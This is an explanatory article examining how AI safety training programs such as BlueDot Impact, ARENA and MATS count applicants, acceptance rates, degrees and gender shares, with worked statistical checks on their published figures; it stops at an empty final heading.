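# Applicant and cohort statistics published by AI safety training programs

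## What the programs are and what their figures count

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. Since about 2021, several organisations have run courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work in the field. BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS are among the best known. All three publish figures on how many people applied and were accepted, what participants had studied, and what alumni do now.

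Each organisation decides which figures to publish and whom to count in them, so "applicant" can refer to different groups in two programs, or in two years of the same program. Who is in the applicant pool depends largely on what a program requires of people before it considers them.

### Kinds of program

An open online course requires the least of its participants. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity are free, online and "cohort-based", meaning that participants work through the material together in discussion groups. Applicants fill in a form. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that in one round BlueDot's staff relied mostly on the answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals over high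 schoolers. The number of places usually depended on how many facilitators BlueDot could find to lead the discussions. Applying takes little effort and the course leaves room for a job or a degree, so the pool is wide. Jones's participants included high schoolers, undergraduates, PhD students, professors and people in senior government roles.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an intensive bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering full time for five weeks. It counted 26 in-person participants in its round of May and June 2026. ARENA looks for applicants who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, care about AI safety, and can explain what the bootcamp would add to their plans. Shortlisted applicants then take a coding test and an interview. ARENA pays for travel, food and accommodation, but participants must be free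 for five weeks, so people who cannot code or cannot take the time off have little reason to apply. The applicant pool is therefore probably more technical than BlueDot's even before ARENA selects anyone.

Mentored research fellowships pair each participant with an established researcher. The largest body of published figures comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program), whose fellows do 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, with some in London. *Summer 2025*, MATS's page on that cohort, lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Applicants first complete a general form, then go through further evaluations that vary by mentor and can include reference checks, coding tests, interviews and work samples. One mentor, Neel Nanda, sets a research task of about 12 hours, according to MATS's advice to applicants. MATS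 accepts applications from adults of any nationality and doesn't require earlier experience in AI safety, but a 12-hour task discourages people who doubt they have a chance.

Some people also go through more than one of these programs. MATS advises prospective applicants to take BlueDot's course or work through ARENA's curriculum, and Jones found that some BlueDot participants had come on MATS's recommendation. Some MATS applicants have therefore already passed another program's selection. Someone who takes BlueDot's course, attends ARENA's bootcamp, completes the MATS fellowship and then joins a safety team can appear as a success in all three programs' alumni figures, so adding those figures together could count the same person three times.

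### From the first form to the alumni survey

Someone who submits the general form for a fellowship like MATS has started an application, and the program may already count them as an applicant. MATS expected this form to take one or two hours for its summer 2026 cohort. If the program also requires separate applications to particular mentors, the application is complete only once the person has submitted those too. Some people stop between the two steps because they find no suitable mentor, run out of time or lose interest. Counts of completed applications exclude them, although the program never rejected them.

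An applicant may next reach a shortlist, a word with no fixed meaning in these documents. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that, in the summer 2026 pool, 804 people reached the stage at which mentors review applications, 519 of them went on to a work test, an interview or a similar step, and 189 were on at least one mentor's ranked list. Any of these groups could be called "shortlisted", and the largest is more than four times the size of the smallest.

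Admissions can likewise be counted in two ways, by offers or by participants. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, but its figure of 98 for summer 2025 is the number of people the program supported, which leaves out anyone who declined an offer. An applicant who accepts becomes a fellow ("scholar" in documents from before 2026) and then either finishes or leaves early. Fellowships appear to lose few people, while free online courses lose more. In BlueDot's March 2024 round, the average drop-out rate was 17%, ranging from 7% among participants who had found the course through a search engine to 33% among those who had come through LinkedIn advertisements. The number of people who "took" a course can therefore be much higher than the number who completed it.

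The last figures come from surveys. Many programs survey participants in the final week, when nearly everyone is still there. All 26 participants in ARENA's 2026 round, for example, rated how much they had enjoyed it. Other surveys go out after participants have left. MATS sent a follow-up survey about five months after the end of its spring 2024 extension phase, which gave selected scholars four more months of funded research. A survey of all alumni may reach a graduate years after she left, and its percentages include her only if she replies.

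### One cohort, two acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the number of people admitted divided by the number of applicants. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, said in an online discussion that the program admitted 4.3% of first-stage applicants for summer 2025, and about 7% of those who completed all stages. Both rates count the same 98 or so people as admitted.

Dividing 98 by the smaller rate, 4.3%, gives about 2,279 people who started an application. Because 4.3% is rounded, the number could be anywhere from about 2,250 to about 2,310. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and 98 divided by 1,454 is 6.7%, which agrees with the larger rate, Kidd's "about 7%". About 825 people, or 36% of those who started an application, did not complete it.

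Two details could change the result slightly, though much less than the choice of pool does. If Kidd's numerator was offers and not fellows, it was probably higher than 98. With 105 offers, the first-stage pool would be about 2,440 and the rate among completed applications 7.2%. The 1,454 may also include people who applied twice. MATS (2026) noted 24 duplicates in the summer 2025 data, in the overview of the selection analysis that includes this count. Without them, the rate with 98 fellows would be 6.9%.

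Comparisons between years depend on which applicants are counted. MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%. The program seems to have become harder to enter compared with the 2025 rate of 7% for completed applications, but easier compared with the rate of 4.3% for first-stage applicants. MATS lists the 2026 pool with the completed applications of earlier cohorts. However, that pool includes 212 people rejected at the first screen, and MATS had shortened the form that year, so it resembles the first-stage applicants of 2025 at least as closely. The 5.7% also counts offers, while the earlier figures may count fellows. These figures don't show whether a given applicant's chances rose or fell.

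### Missing answers and small groups

A survey's response rate is the share of people asked who answered. Suppose a program surveys its 100 alumni, 50 reply, and 40 of those work in AI safety. The program can accurately report that 80% of respondents work in the field. Among all 100 alumni, the share could be as low as 40%, if none of the non-respondents do, or as high as 90%, if all of them do. People with good news are more likely to reply. MATS cautioned that its alumni survey is voluntary and leans toward engaged and successful alumni, and recommended reading the results as an upper bound.

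Application forms have the same problem on a smaller scale, because people skip questions. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives a gender breakdown for 845 summer 2025 applicants (597 men, 228 women and 20 non-binary people). The other 609 people who completed applications, 42% of the 1,454 total, have no usable answer. Women were 27% of those who answered. Their share of all completed applications could be anywhere from 16% to 58%, though the upper limit is implausible. The 27% is a fair estimate only if men and women skipped the question about equally often, which can't be checked from the data.

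Small groups bring a different kind of uncertainty. In summer 2026, 1 of 25 non-binary applicants cleared the mentors' bar for admission, a rate of 4.0%, against 76 of 918 men, or 8.3%. One more success among the 25 would have brought the two rates almost level. A confidence interval expresses this. It is the range of true rates compatible with the observed rate at a stated level, usually 95%. MATS's interval for the non-binary applicants runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, and for the men from 6.7% to 10.2%. Both match a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

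(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the size of the group, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. As n grows, the terms divided by n shrink and the interval narrows around p. The formula accounts only for chance, not for the people who left the gender question blank, so it understates the real uncertainty.

Older selection programs have established practices on both points. The Marshall Scholarships send American graduates to British universities. Their *Application Demographics Report* (2026) shows that women were 59.0% of the 1,023 applicants endorsed by a university, 49.4% of the 156 shortlisted and 44.2% of the 43 selected, with a separate row at every stage for people who did not respond. The National Resident Matching Program, which places doctors in US hospital training posts, excluded any data point based on fewer than 25 respondents from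 its 2025 *Charting Outcomes*, and disclosed that 85.3% of its 47,202 active applicants had consented to the use of their data. MATS set a minimum of five for its gender table. With a minimum of 25, only one of its four cohort figures for non-binary applicants would have appeared.

### Why programs publish

Staff produced much of this detail to improve the next round. Jones wrote his retrospective mainly for himself and one colleague, and it includes results unflattering to the program. BlueDot's highest-rated applicants were hardly more likely than the rest to submit a high-quality project (14% against 12%), and paid advertisements brought in no strong participants. MATS did its 2026 analysis to design the selection process for its autumn cohort, and lists the data errors at the end. Reviews like these tend to give denominators because the staff needed them.

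Other documents have funders among their readers. ARENA described its January and February 2026 round as arguably the most successful of its "2025 grant period". It judges every round by the same four criteria: finding good participants, raising their skills, connecting them with the AI safety community, and speeding their move into the field. The last three concern only people who were admitted, which may explain why a report based on these criteria contains more about participants than about rejected applicants. Many reports serve several purposes. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues set out to explain the program, evaluate its impact and find things to improve.

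A low acceptance rate is popular but ambiguous evidence of a program's quality. Kidd pointed out that MATS's rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, to 4.3% in summer 2025. He was arguing about whether the program increasingly drew people who wanted a prestigious and well-paid career in machine learning, and his critic replied that a falling rate was what one would expect if it did. The critic has a point, because the rate falls whenever applications grow faster than places, whatever the new applicants' motives. Kidd also cited mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, all of which had risen. These are better evidence, although the critic thought they mostly measured machine-learning skill.

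Programs favour short, encouraging figures when recruiting. In its call for applications to the cohort before summer 2026, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. In the summer 2026 call, MATS dropped the cut-off date and wrote that approximately 80% of alumni "now work directly" in the field. The date matters because recent fellows are often still in the program's funded extension or looking for a job. MATS's advice page likewise gives the share of applicants selected as "about 4-7%". The ends of that range match Kidd's two rates for summer 2025, but a reader would naturally assume it reflects variation between cohorts or mentors.

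SPAR is a part-time remote program in which people apply to individual mentors' projects. Its *Advice for applying* reports that the chance of getting at least one place in autumn 2025 was 13% for people who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. These are shares of people, and the share of applications accepted would be much lower because one person can submit ten. SPAR concludes from the figures that people should apply widely. Extra applications surely help, since each mentor decides separately, but people who complete more of them may also be keener or better prepared. The gap between 13% and 33% therefore probably overstates how much the same person would gain by applying to more projects.

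## The MATS retrospectives of 2023 and early 2024

MATS reported on its cohorts of summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 in two long retrospectives. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) covers that summer's 60 scholars and 15 mentors. In May 2024, Rocket and colleagues published the equivalent for the 63 scholars of winter 2023-24. Both are now historical, because fewer than 500 people applied to each cohort, less than a quarter of the number for summer 2026, and MATS has since changed how it selects people.

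### Two acceptance rates of 15%

MATS gave an acceptance rate of 15% for each cohort but calculated the two rates differently. The summer 2023 rate is based on the 69 of 461 applicants whom MATS accepted for the Training Phase, a month of remote study. Sixty people then took part in the Research Phase, two months of work with a mentor, 50 of them in person and 10 remotely. For the winter cohort, MATS counted only the 63 of 429 applicants who reached the Research Phase. This left out 20 people whom the mentor Neel Nanda had accepted for his own training phase but did not take further.

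Counting the same stage both times makes the cohorts comparable:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Accepted for any phase | 69 (15.0%) | 83 (19.3%) |
| Reached the Research Phase | 60 (13.0%) | 63 (14.7%) |

The 83 is the sum of Nanda's 30 trainees and the other mentors' 53 scholars, on the assumption that Nanda's applicants are among the 429. On either count, the winter cohort was slightly easier to enter, though the gap at the Research Phase is small enough to be due to chance. Nanda's applicants faced a second selection that most others did not. According to MATS's call for applications to the winter cohort, nine of the 19 people who completed his summer training continued. In winter, 10 of 30 continued.

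Cohorts are easy to mix up in figures like these. A reader of MATS's summer 2023 call asked how many people apply and what the acceptance rate was, and was told that summer 2023 had 460 applicants and that "our last cohort" had included 57 scholars. Dividing 57 by 460 gives 12%, but this is not the acceptance rate of either cohort because the two numbers come from different cohorts.

Acceptance rates differed far more between mentors than between cohorts, from 0% to 31% in summer and from 2.6% to 33% in winter. The mentor with the 0% rate received no application that met their standards. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a mentor was demanding. MATS could not fund as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so its executive team decided how many places each mentor could fill. A popular mentor with two places would have had a low rate however good the applicants were. A rate of 2.6%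 could be one acceptance among 38 applicants, or two among 77.

The average of the mentors' acceptance rates also doesn't equal the program's rate, because people could apply to several mentors. Suppose 100 people all apply to the same three mentors, and each mentor accepts five people, with no overlap. Every mentor's rate is 5%, but the program's rate is 15%.

### Students and degrees

Of the summer 2023 scholars, 30% were students, including 10% in a master's program and 10% in a PhD program. If all 60 scholars answered, that is 18 students, with six in master's programs and six in PhD programs, so the other six were probably undergraduates. Across the cohort, 88% had at least a bachelor's degree and 13% already had a PhD. Rocket and colleagues also grouped the scholars by the highest degree each held or was working towards. By that measure, 23% were at PhD level (the 13% with a PhD plus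 the 10% studying for one), 40% were at master's level and 37% were at bachelor's level or below.

For winter, Rocket and colleagues gave two sets of figures that at first seem to conflict. In their summary, 17% of scholars had a master's as their highest level of education and 10% had a PhD, while 48% were studying for a degree of some kind. In the main text, 30% "had at most a master's degree or were in a master's program" and 28% had a PhD or were in a PhD program. The difference is in where the students go. The summary puts all students in one group, and the main text places each student with the people who already hold the degree that the student is working towards. If the summary counts each person once, subtraction gives the size of every group:

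| Group | Share of winter scholars | Place in the summary | Place in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college education | 3% | Not listed | No college education |
| Bachelor's students | 17% | Students | Bachelor's level |
| Bachelor's degree, not studying | 21% | Not listed | Bachelor's level |
| Master's students | 13% | Students | Master's level |
| Master's degree, not studying | 17% | Master's | Master's level |
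| PhD students | 18% | Students | PhD level |
| PhD | 10% | PhD | PhD level |

Ten percent of the scholars had finished a PhD and another 18% were still working on one, so 10% and 28% are both correct, depending on whether students are included. The estimates would shift a little if some PhD students were counted among the 17% with a master's. The published percentages all fit a base of 60 people better than 63, so three scholars may not have answered.

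The share of participants who held or were pursuing a PhD rose from 23% in the summer cohort to 28% in the winter cohort, while the share who had finished one fell from 13% to 10%, or from about eight people to six. The summer's 23% and the winter's 10% are not comparable, because only the first includes PhDs in progress. The share of students changed more, rising from 30% to 48%. In both reports MATS said that it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers, but neither cohort's figures suggest that it was doing so yet.

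Neither report gives the gender or country of applicants or scholars. MATS organised outings in both cohorts for scholars from underrepresented backgrounds, which the winter report listed as including women, people of color, LGBTQ+ scholars and others, but it published no count of any of these groups. It also warned applicants from outside the United States that a B-1 business visa could take much longer to obtain than the visa waiver open to citizens of certain countries. That could have affected who was able to come to Berkeley, but we can't tell without figures on country.

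### What scholars would otherwise have done

Both reports include scholars' answers to a question about what they would have done without MATS. In summer 2023, 50% said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied independently to build their skills, and 41% might have worked at a tech company. Scholars could choose more than one answer.

The winter figures are lower: 24% would have done alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) without a mentor, 21% would have worked at a tech company outside alignment, 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. Rocket and colleagues noted in their summary that scholars could give multiple responses, but their main text quoted the instruction to "pick the category that best describes your most likely counterfactual situation". The instruction is the better evidence,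 and the four shares add up to only 71%, which fits one answer per person. If so, the drop from 41% to 21% for tech companies is weak evidence that the scholars themselves differed, because far more people will name a tech job as one possibility than will pick it as the most likely.

The answers affect how much credit MATS can take for its alumni's later careers. A scholar who would otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research with another mentor probably gained less from MATS than one who would have stayed in a software job. About 37% of the winter cohort would have done alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. Most scholars with a mentor available elsewhere were students. In summer, 13 scholars would probably have done mentored research without MATS, though not always in AI safety, and ten of them were students. In winter, there were eight, including four undergraduates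 and three graduate students. Universities already provide supervisors, so a mentor may be worth more to people who have left university.

Rocket and colleagues also asked the summer scholars how usefully they would have spent the summer without MATS. Nine answered "somewhat less usefully" and eight answered "much less usefully". Only 17 of the 60 scholars filled in this optional survey, and they were probably the more satisfied ones.

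### How mentors chose scholars

MATS first chose its mentors and then let each mentor choose scholars, because it considered mentors the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. People applied to particular mentors, who judged them mainly on their answers to the mentor's questions and on their research experience. The questions could be hard. Nanda asked summer applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 20, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. In winter, another mentor asked for the applicant's favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system. MATS told applicants that a strong application to one mentor could be worth more than moderate applications to several, which makes sense when one application can take 10 hours. SPAR later gave nearly the opposite advice, telling people to apply widely.

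MATS also described its ideal applicant as someone who understood alignment research about as well as a person who had completed the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals. The applicant would also have done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, and strongly want a career in alignment. In winter MATS added that engineering experience could replace research experience for some mentors. It encouraged people who didn't meet these criteria to apply, and said that several past scholars had got in without expecting to. Even so, a call for postgraduate research experience will mostly attract people with postgraduate training, which explains part of the degree figures above.

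MATS accepted that the difficult application process would put off some promising people. It had limited mentor time and believed that a small number of scholars would account for most of the program's impact, so it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. After summer 2023, it concluded that it had still not been strict enough. It expected that some scholars in the Research Phase would not do research valuable enough to justify the mentor time spent on them, and thought that better application questions could have identified them. It therefore introduced the programming test.

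### The programming test

For winter 2023-24, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming ability. It wanted to test everyone who applied to a mentor in empirical research but could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read the applications first and choose who would take the test.

Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. The second figure can only cover applicants who took the test, since the others had no score. If the first also covers only test-takers, a perfect scorer was about 3.8 times as likely to be accepted as anyone else who took it:

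(0.40 / 0.15) ÷ (0.60 / 0.85) ≈ 3.8

The accepted group's higher scores show only that mentors tended to accept people who did well on the test, not that the test picked out the right people. MATS had bought the test so that mentors could use the scores. If mentors had taken the scores seriously, the accepted group would have scored higher than the rest even if the scores were random numbers. To find out whether the scores predicted good research, MATS would have to compare the later work of high and low scorers. Mentors rated 56 of the winter scholars halfway through the program, but Rocket and colleagues did not report whether the ratings rose with the test scores. MATS gathered later evidence on the test when it chose its summer 2026 fellows.

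Even that comparison would have been limited, because applicants whom mentors rejected from their written applications never took the test. Nobody knows how many of them were good programmers. Mentors also weighted the scores differently. They rejected some applicants with perfect scores, and two mentors accepted most of the scholars with lower ones. One of those two rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later told MATS that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. For the next cohort, MATS bought enough tests to screen everyone applying to mentors who needed engineers.

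### Advertising in 2023

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied to critics who thought that programs like MATS were growing the field too fast and training people who would end up advancing AI instead of making it safer. He wrote that MATS advertised mostly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on the job boards of AGI Safety Fundamentals and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He also described barriers that MATS had deliberately set up, including stipends well below what its typical scholar could earn in an industry internship.

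Kidd cited 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" as evidence that scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. He was probably right about where scholars came from, given where MATS advertised. However, the answers came from the summer 2023 interest form, which took about a minute and which anyone could fill in to get updates, so they don't show how admitted scholars had heard of MATS.

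MATS advertised more widely for summer 2023. In a comment on Kidd's post, MATS said that it had posted on Twitter and been mentioned on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It had also targeted AI safety student groups, which had been growing. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants from these sources".

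This was an early impression, formed while applications were still open. It also concerned the number of applicants, whereas MATS had expected a fall in their quality. The small influx from TikTok makes a large fall less likely, since a few weak applicants would hardly change the average, but MATS never published a measure of quality that could show whether it fell. MATS promised updated applicant statistics once applications closed. The December retrospective gave the total of 461 applicants but did not divide them by channel or compare them with earlier pools. It described the cohort's talent as impressive, but mentors had already selected those people from the applicant pool.

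The new channels mainly reached students and the general public. In the same comment, MATS said that postdocs usually made up about 10% of its scholars and that it wanted more of them. It relied on the AI safety community to advertise to senior researchers, but doubted that the community was doing this well.

### The stipend cut

AI Safety Support, a separate organisation, gave MATS scholars their stipends as grants, at $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, the following winter. The cut followed a survey in which MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. That average includes the 35% who would have taken part without a stipend; the others averaged $3,486 a month. Asked about their low answers, some alumni mentioned savings, jobs to return to, or the free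 housing and food. MATS settled on $30 an hour partly because that rate would have been enough for 85% of the alumni.

Rocket and colleagues acknowledged the survey's main problem, which is survivorship bias. Anyone who found the stipend too low would not have joined the program, and so could not be among the alumni. The alumni also knew how valuable the program had turned out to be, which applicants can't know. MATS replied that these caveats would apply however high the stipend was, which is true but means that a survey of alumni can't find the right stipend. It can show that most people who came at the old rate would also have come at the new one.

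Even among alumni, 15% would not have come at $30 an hour, or nine people in a cohort of 60. MATS did not publish who they were. If they were mostly people leaving well-paid jobs, the cut worked against MATS's aim of attracting experienced researchers and engineers. The next cohort had fewer applicants (429, down from 461), and the share of students rose from 30% to 48%, as one would expect if the lower rate had put off people with salaries. But 16 of the 23 mentors listed for winter were new, which could also have changed who applied, and in groups of about 60 the rise in students is at the edge of what chance could produce.

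MATS estimated that the lower rate let it accept about 18 more scholars than it could have at $40 an hour. That seems slightly high, unless MATS was also counting Nanda's trainees. Cutting the cost per person by a quarter lets a fixed budget support at most a third more people, which accounts for about 16 of the 63 scholars.

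## MATS applicants from 2024 to 2026

A website dated 10 May 2026 has the most complete figures on people who applied to MATS after winter 2023-24. It contains 31 short analyses of application data for five cohorts, from 6.0 (summer 2024) to 10.0 (summer 2026), and its stated purpose was to help design selection for cohort 11.0 (autumn 2026). Nearly all public information about the gender, race and degrees of recent MATS applicants comes from it.

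### Who made the analysis

The site names no author, but MATS staff very likely produced the analysis or asked for it. It uses data that only MATS holds, including five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations of fellows and replies to an alumni survey. One of its summary pages, MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, credits someone called Sanyu with spotting a fault in the application form, and the MATS staff page says a person of that name runs the application process.

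MATS is not known to have publicly endorsed the site, which is separate from MATS's own website. MATS doesn't mention it on its staff page, in its advice to applicants, or in its calls for the autumn 2026 and winter 2027 cohorts. The site looks more like a working document than a finished report.

An AI coding assistant probably did much of the work. The front page is labeled "Generated 2026-05-10", and the notes on errors mention "checkpoints" and a caveat "saved to project memory", which is how such assistants keep notes between sessions. But the front page of the MATS analysis also has recommendations in the first person, with no explanation on the site of who "I" is or how much a person wrote or checked.

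MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a fault that had emptied several columns of data, including the one that records whether any mentor had ranked an applicant. A check before the main analysis caught the fault, and 16 automated tests now check for it. The counts also agree with Kidd's separate statement that MATS took about 7% of completed applications for summer 2025. The written conclusions seem to have been checked less than the code, because several contradict the tables they summarise.

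### Pool size and degrees

The table below lists each cohort's pool size and four degree shares, as reported in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and adds the sum of those shares.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (summer 2024) | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
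| 7.0 (winter 2024-25) | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 (winter 2025-26) | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

MATS wrote that the applicant pool for 10.0 was about twice the size of the pool for 7.0, but it was two and a half times as large. This comparison exaggerates the growth because 10.0 is a summer cohort and 7.0 was a winter one. Both winter cohorts drew fewer applications than the summer before, perhaps because students are free in summer. Applications for the summer cohort rose by 23% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

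Even the 52% growth may be due in large part to MATS shortening its application form for summer 2026. If the 2,203 applicants that summer are better compared with the roughly 2,280 people who started an application for summer 2025, interest in the summer program did not grow.

The five cohorts received 7,022 completed applications from a smaller number of people. MATS removed duplicates within each cohort, but someone who applied to three cohorts counts three times in the total. Of the summer 2026 applicants, 567 (about a quarter) had applied to MATS before.

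In the table, the bachelor's share of applicants fell from 44% to 35% over the first four cohorts and then stayed there, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% before dropping to 8% in the last cohort. This is close to the opposite of MATS's conclusion that the pool was slowly becoming less credentialed, with a growing bachelor's share and a modestly shrinking doctoral share. MATS repeated that conclusion in *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, its summary of the comparisons between cohorts.

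That drop is hard to believe. If it were real, the number of doctoral applicants would have fallen from about 360 to about 180 while the pool grew by 70%. The four shares for 10.0 also add up to only 75%. MATS left people with no recorded degree level out of the table, so about 550 applicants are missing from it. For the doctoral share to have stayed at 28%, about 440 of those 550 would need to be doctoral applicants.

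People skipping the question would be unlikely to produce so many, but a new form could if it worded its doctoral options differently and the software that sorts answers into four levels failed to recognise one of them. The "no college" group also vanished, although at 2% of the pool it would have had about 44 people. The form did change in other ways that year, including a new question on whether applicants were currently studying. A changed form is therefore the best explanation, though only the original answers could confirm it. The first four cohorts, in which the doctoral share rose, are better evidence of whether MATS applicants are becoming more or less qualified.

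The table also doesn't show whether PhD students are counted as doctoral or under the degree they already have. Among the winter 2023-24 scholars, counting PhD students as doctoral raised the doctoral share from 10% to 28%.

### Gender

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers the four cohorts from 7.0 to 10.0. It leaves out 6.0 because MATS did not collect demographic data for that cohort. "Passed" means that an applicant met the mentors' standard. For 7.0 and 8.0, MATS had to estimate who passed from other records.

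| Cohort | Gender | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | Men | 377 | 31 | 8.2% | 5.9–11.4% |
| | Women | 126 | 14 | 11.1% | 6.7–17.8% |
| | Non-binary | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| 8.0 | Men | 597 | 42 | 7.0% | 5.2–9.4% |
| | Women | 228 | 12 | 5.3% | 3.0–9.0% |
| | Non-binary | 20 | 2 | 10.0% | 2.8–30.1% |
| 9.0 | Men | 484 | 45 | 9.3% | 7.0–12.2% |
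| | Women | 205 | 21 | 10.2% | 6.8–15.2% |
| | Non-binary | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 5.1–47.7% |
| 10.0 | Men | 918 | 76 | 8.3% | 6.7–10.2% |
| | Women | 430 | 30 | 7.0% | 4.9–9.8% |
| | Non-binary | 25 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.7–19.5% |

Dividing these counts by one another and by the number of completed applications gives the shares below.

| | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications with a recorded gender | 517 (59%) | 845 (58%) | 700 (54%) | 1,373 (62%) |
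| Women's share of those | 24% | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| Non-binary share of those | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Women's share of those who passed | 14 of 47 (30%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 21 of 68 (31%) | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Women's share of the applicants who gave their gender rose in every cohort, from 24% in 7.0 to 31% in 10.0. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but a change in who answered could still explain it. If women had made up 31% of all applicants in both cohorts, only 46% of them would have answered in 7.0, against 65% of everyone else, and 62% of both groups would have answered in 10.0. There is no sign of such a shift, so the growth is probably real.

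MATS also wrote that the share of "Women and Non-binary applicants" had grown. The combined share rose from 27% to 33%, but all of the growth came from women. The non-binary share was lower in 10.0 than in 7.0, although the difference means little with 11 to 25 non-binary applicants per cohort.

The number of women in the applicant pool has grown, but their share of those who pass has moved between 21% and 31% with no clear direction. Only 47 to 107 people with a recorded gender passed in each cohort, so a small trend would be hard to detect.

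### Pass rates and equal treatment

MATS noted that the intervals for men and women overlap in every cohort and described the outcomes as broadly comparable. Overlapping intervals are weak support for this, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. When the intervals are equally wide, they stop overlapping only once the rates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for statistical significance. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a rate.

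A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. For summer 2026, men's pass rate was 1.3 percentage points higher than women's, with an interval from 1.7 points higher for women to 4.3 points higher for men. The data are compatible both with equal rates and with women passing at little more than half the men's rate. With a cohort of this size, a gap would be reliably detectable only if women's true rate were about 4.5% or lower, against 8.3% for men.

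In the four cohorts combined, 77 of 989 women passed (7.8%), compared with 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%). Women's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 26% below men's to 23% above. Among applicants who gave their gender, this rules out a very large disadvantage for women but not a moderate one. People who applied more than once are counted each time, so the real uncertainty is slightly greater.

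MATS compared pass rates by gender to see whether its new process for summer 2026, with central and partly blinded review, had changed outcomes. Women passed slightly more often than men in the previous three cohorts (8.4% against 8.1%) and slightly less often in summer 2026. The change could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear from these figures whether the new process helped or hurt women.

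Equal pass rates, even if measured precisely, would not show that men and women were treated equally. If the women who applied were better qualified on average, equal rates could hide a bias against them. Unequal rates can also arise without bias. In summer 2026, 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track (experimental research on AI systems) received an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy. If women chose policy more often than men, their overall rate would be lower even if every track treated men and women identically. Testing for bias would require comparing men and women with similar qualifications in the same track, but MATS's tables don't separate gender by track.

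The missing gender answers matter even more. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 189 people ranked by at least one mentor in summer 2026. The gender table accounts for only 107, so if being ranked is the same as passing, the other 82 have no recorded gender. That would be a pass rate of 9.9% among the roughly 830 applicants with no recorded gender, compared with 7.8% among those who answered.

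Suppose 31% of the 830 were women, the same share as among the people who answered. If 30 of the 82 successful applicants were women, men and women would have passed at the same overall rate. If 20 were women, men would have passed at a higher rate (9.4% against 7.2%), and if 40 were, women would have (10.1% against 8.0%).

The earlier cohorts have the same gap. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which examines the coding test, counts 60 test-takers who passed in 7.0 and 72 in 8.0. The gender table includes only 47 and 56 successful applicants, so it omits at least 13 and 16, respectively. MATS presumably knows the gender of most people it admitted, so it could fill in much of this gap without asking applicants again.

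### Race

MATS also compared pass rates by race for the six largest groups, leaving out any group with fewer than 10 people in a cohort. It concluded only that the results were hard to interpret, because most groups were small and many people in MATS 9.0 had no recorded race.

Both problems are serious. If 40 people from one group applied and three passed, the pass rate would be 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 19.9%. The group's true rate could therefore be a third of the average or more than twice it. The gap in 9.0 is especially unfortunate because 9.0 was the last cohort before the new review process, which makes it the natural comparison for 10.0. People from different countries may also understand the same racial categories differently.

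### Country and previous field

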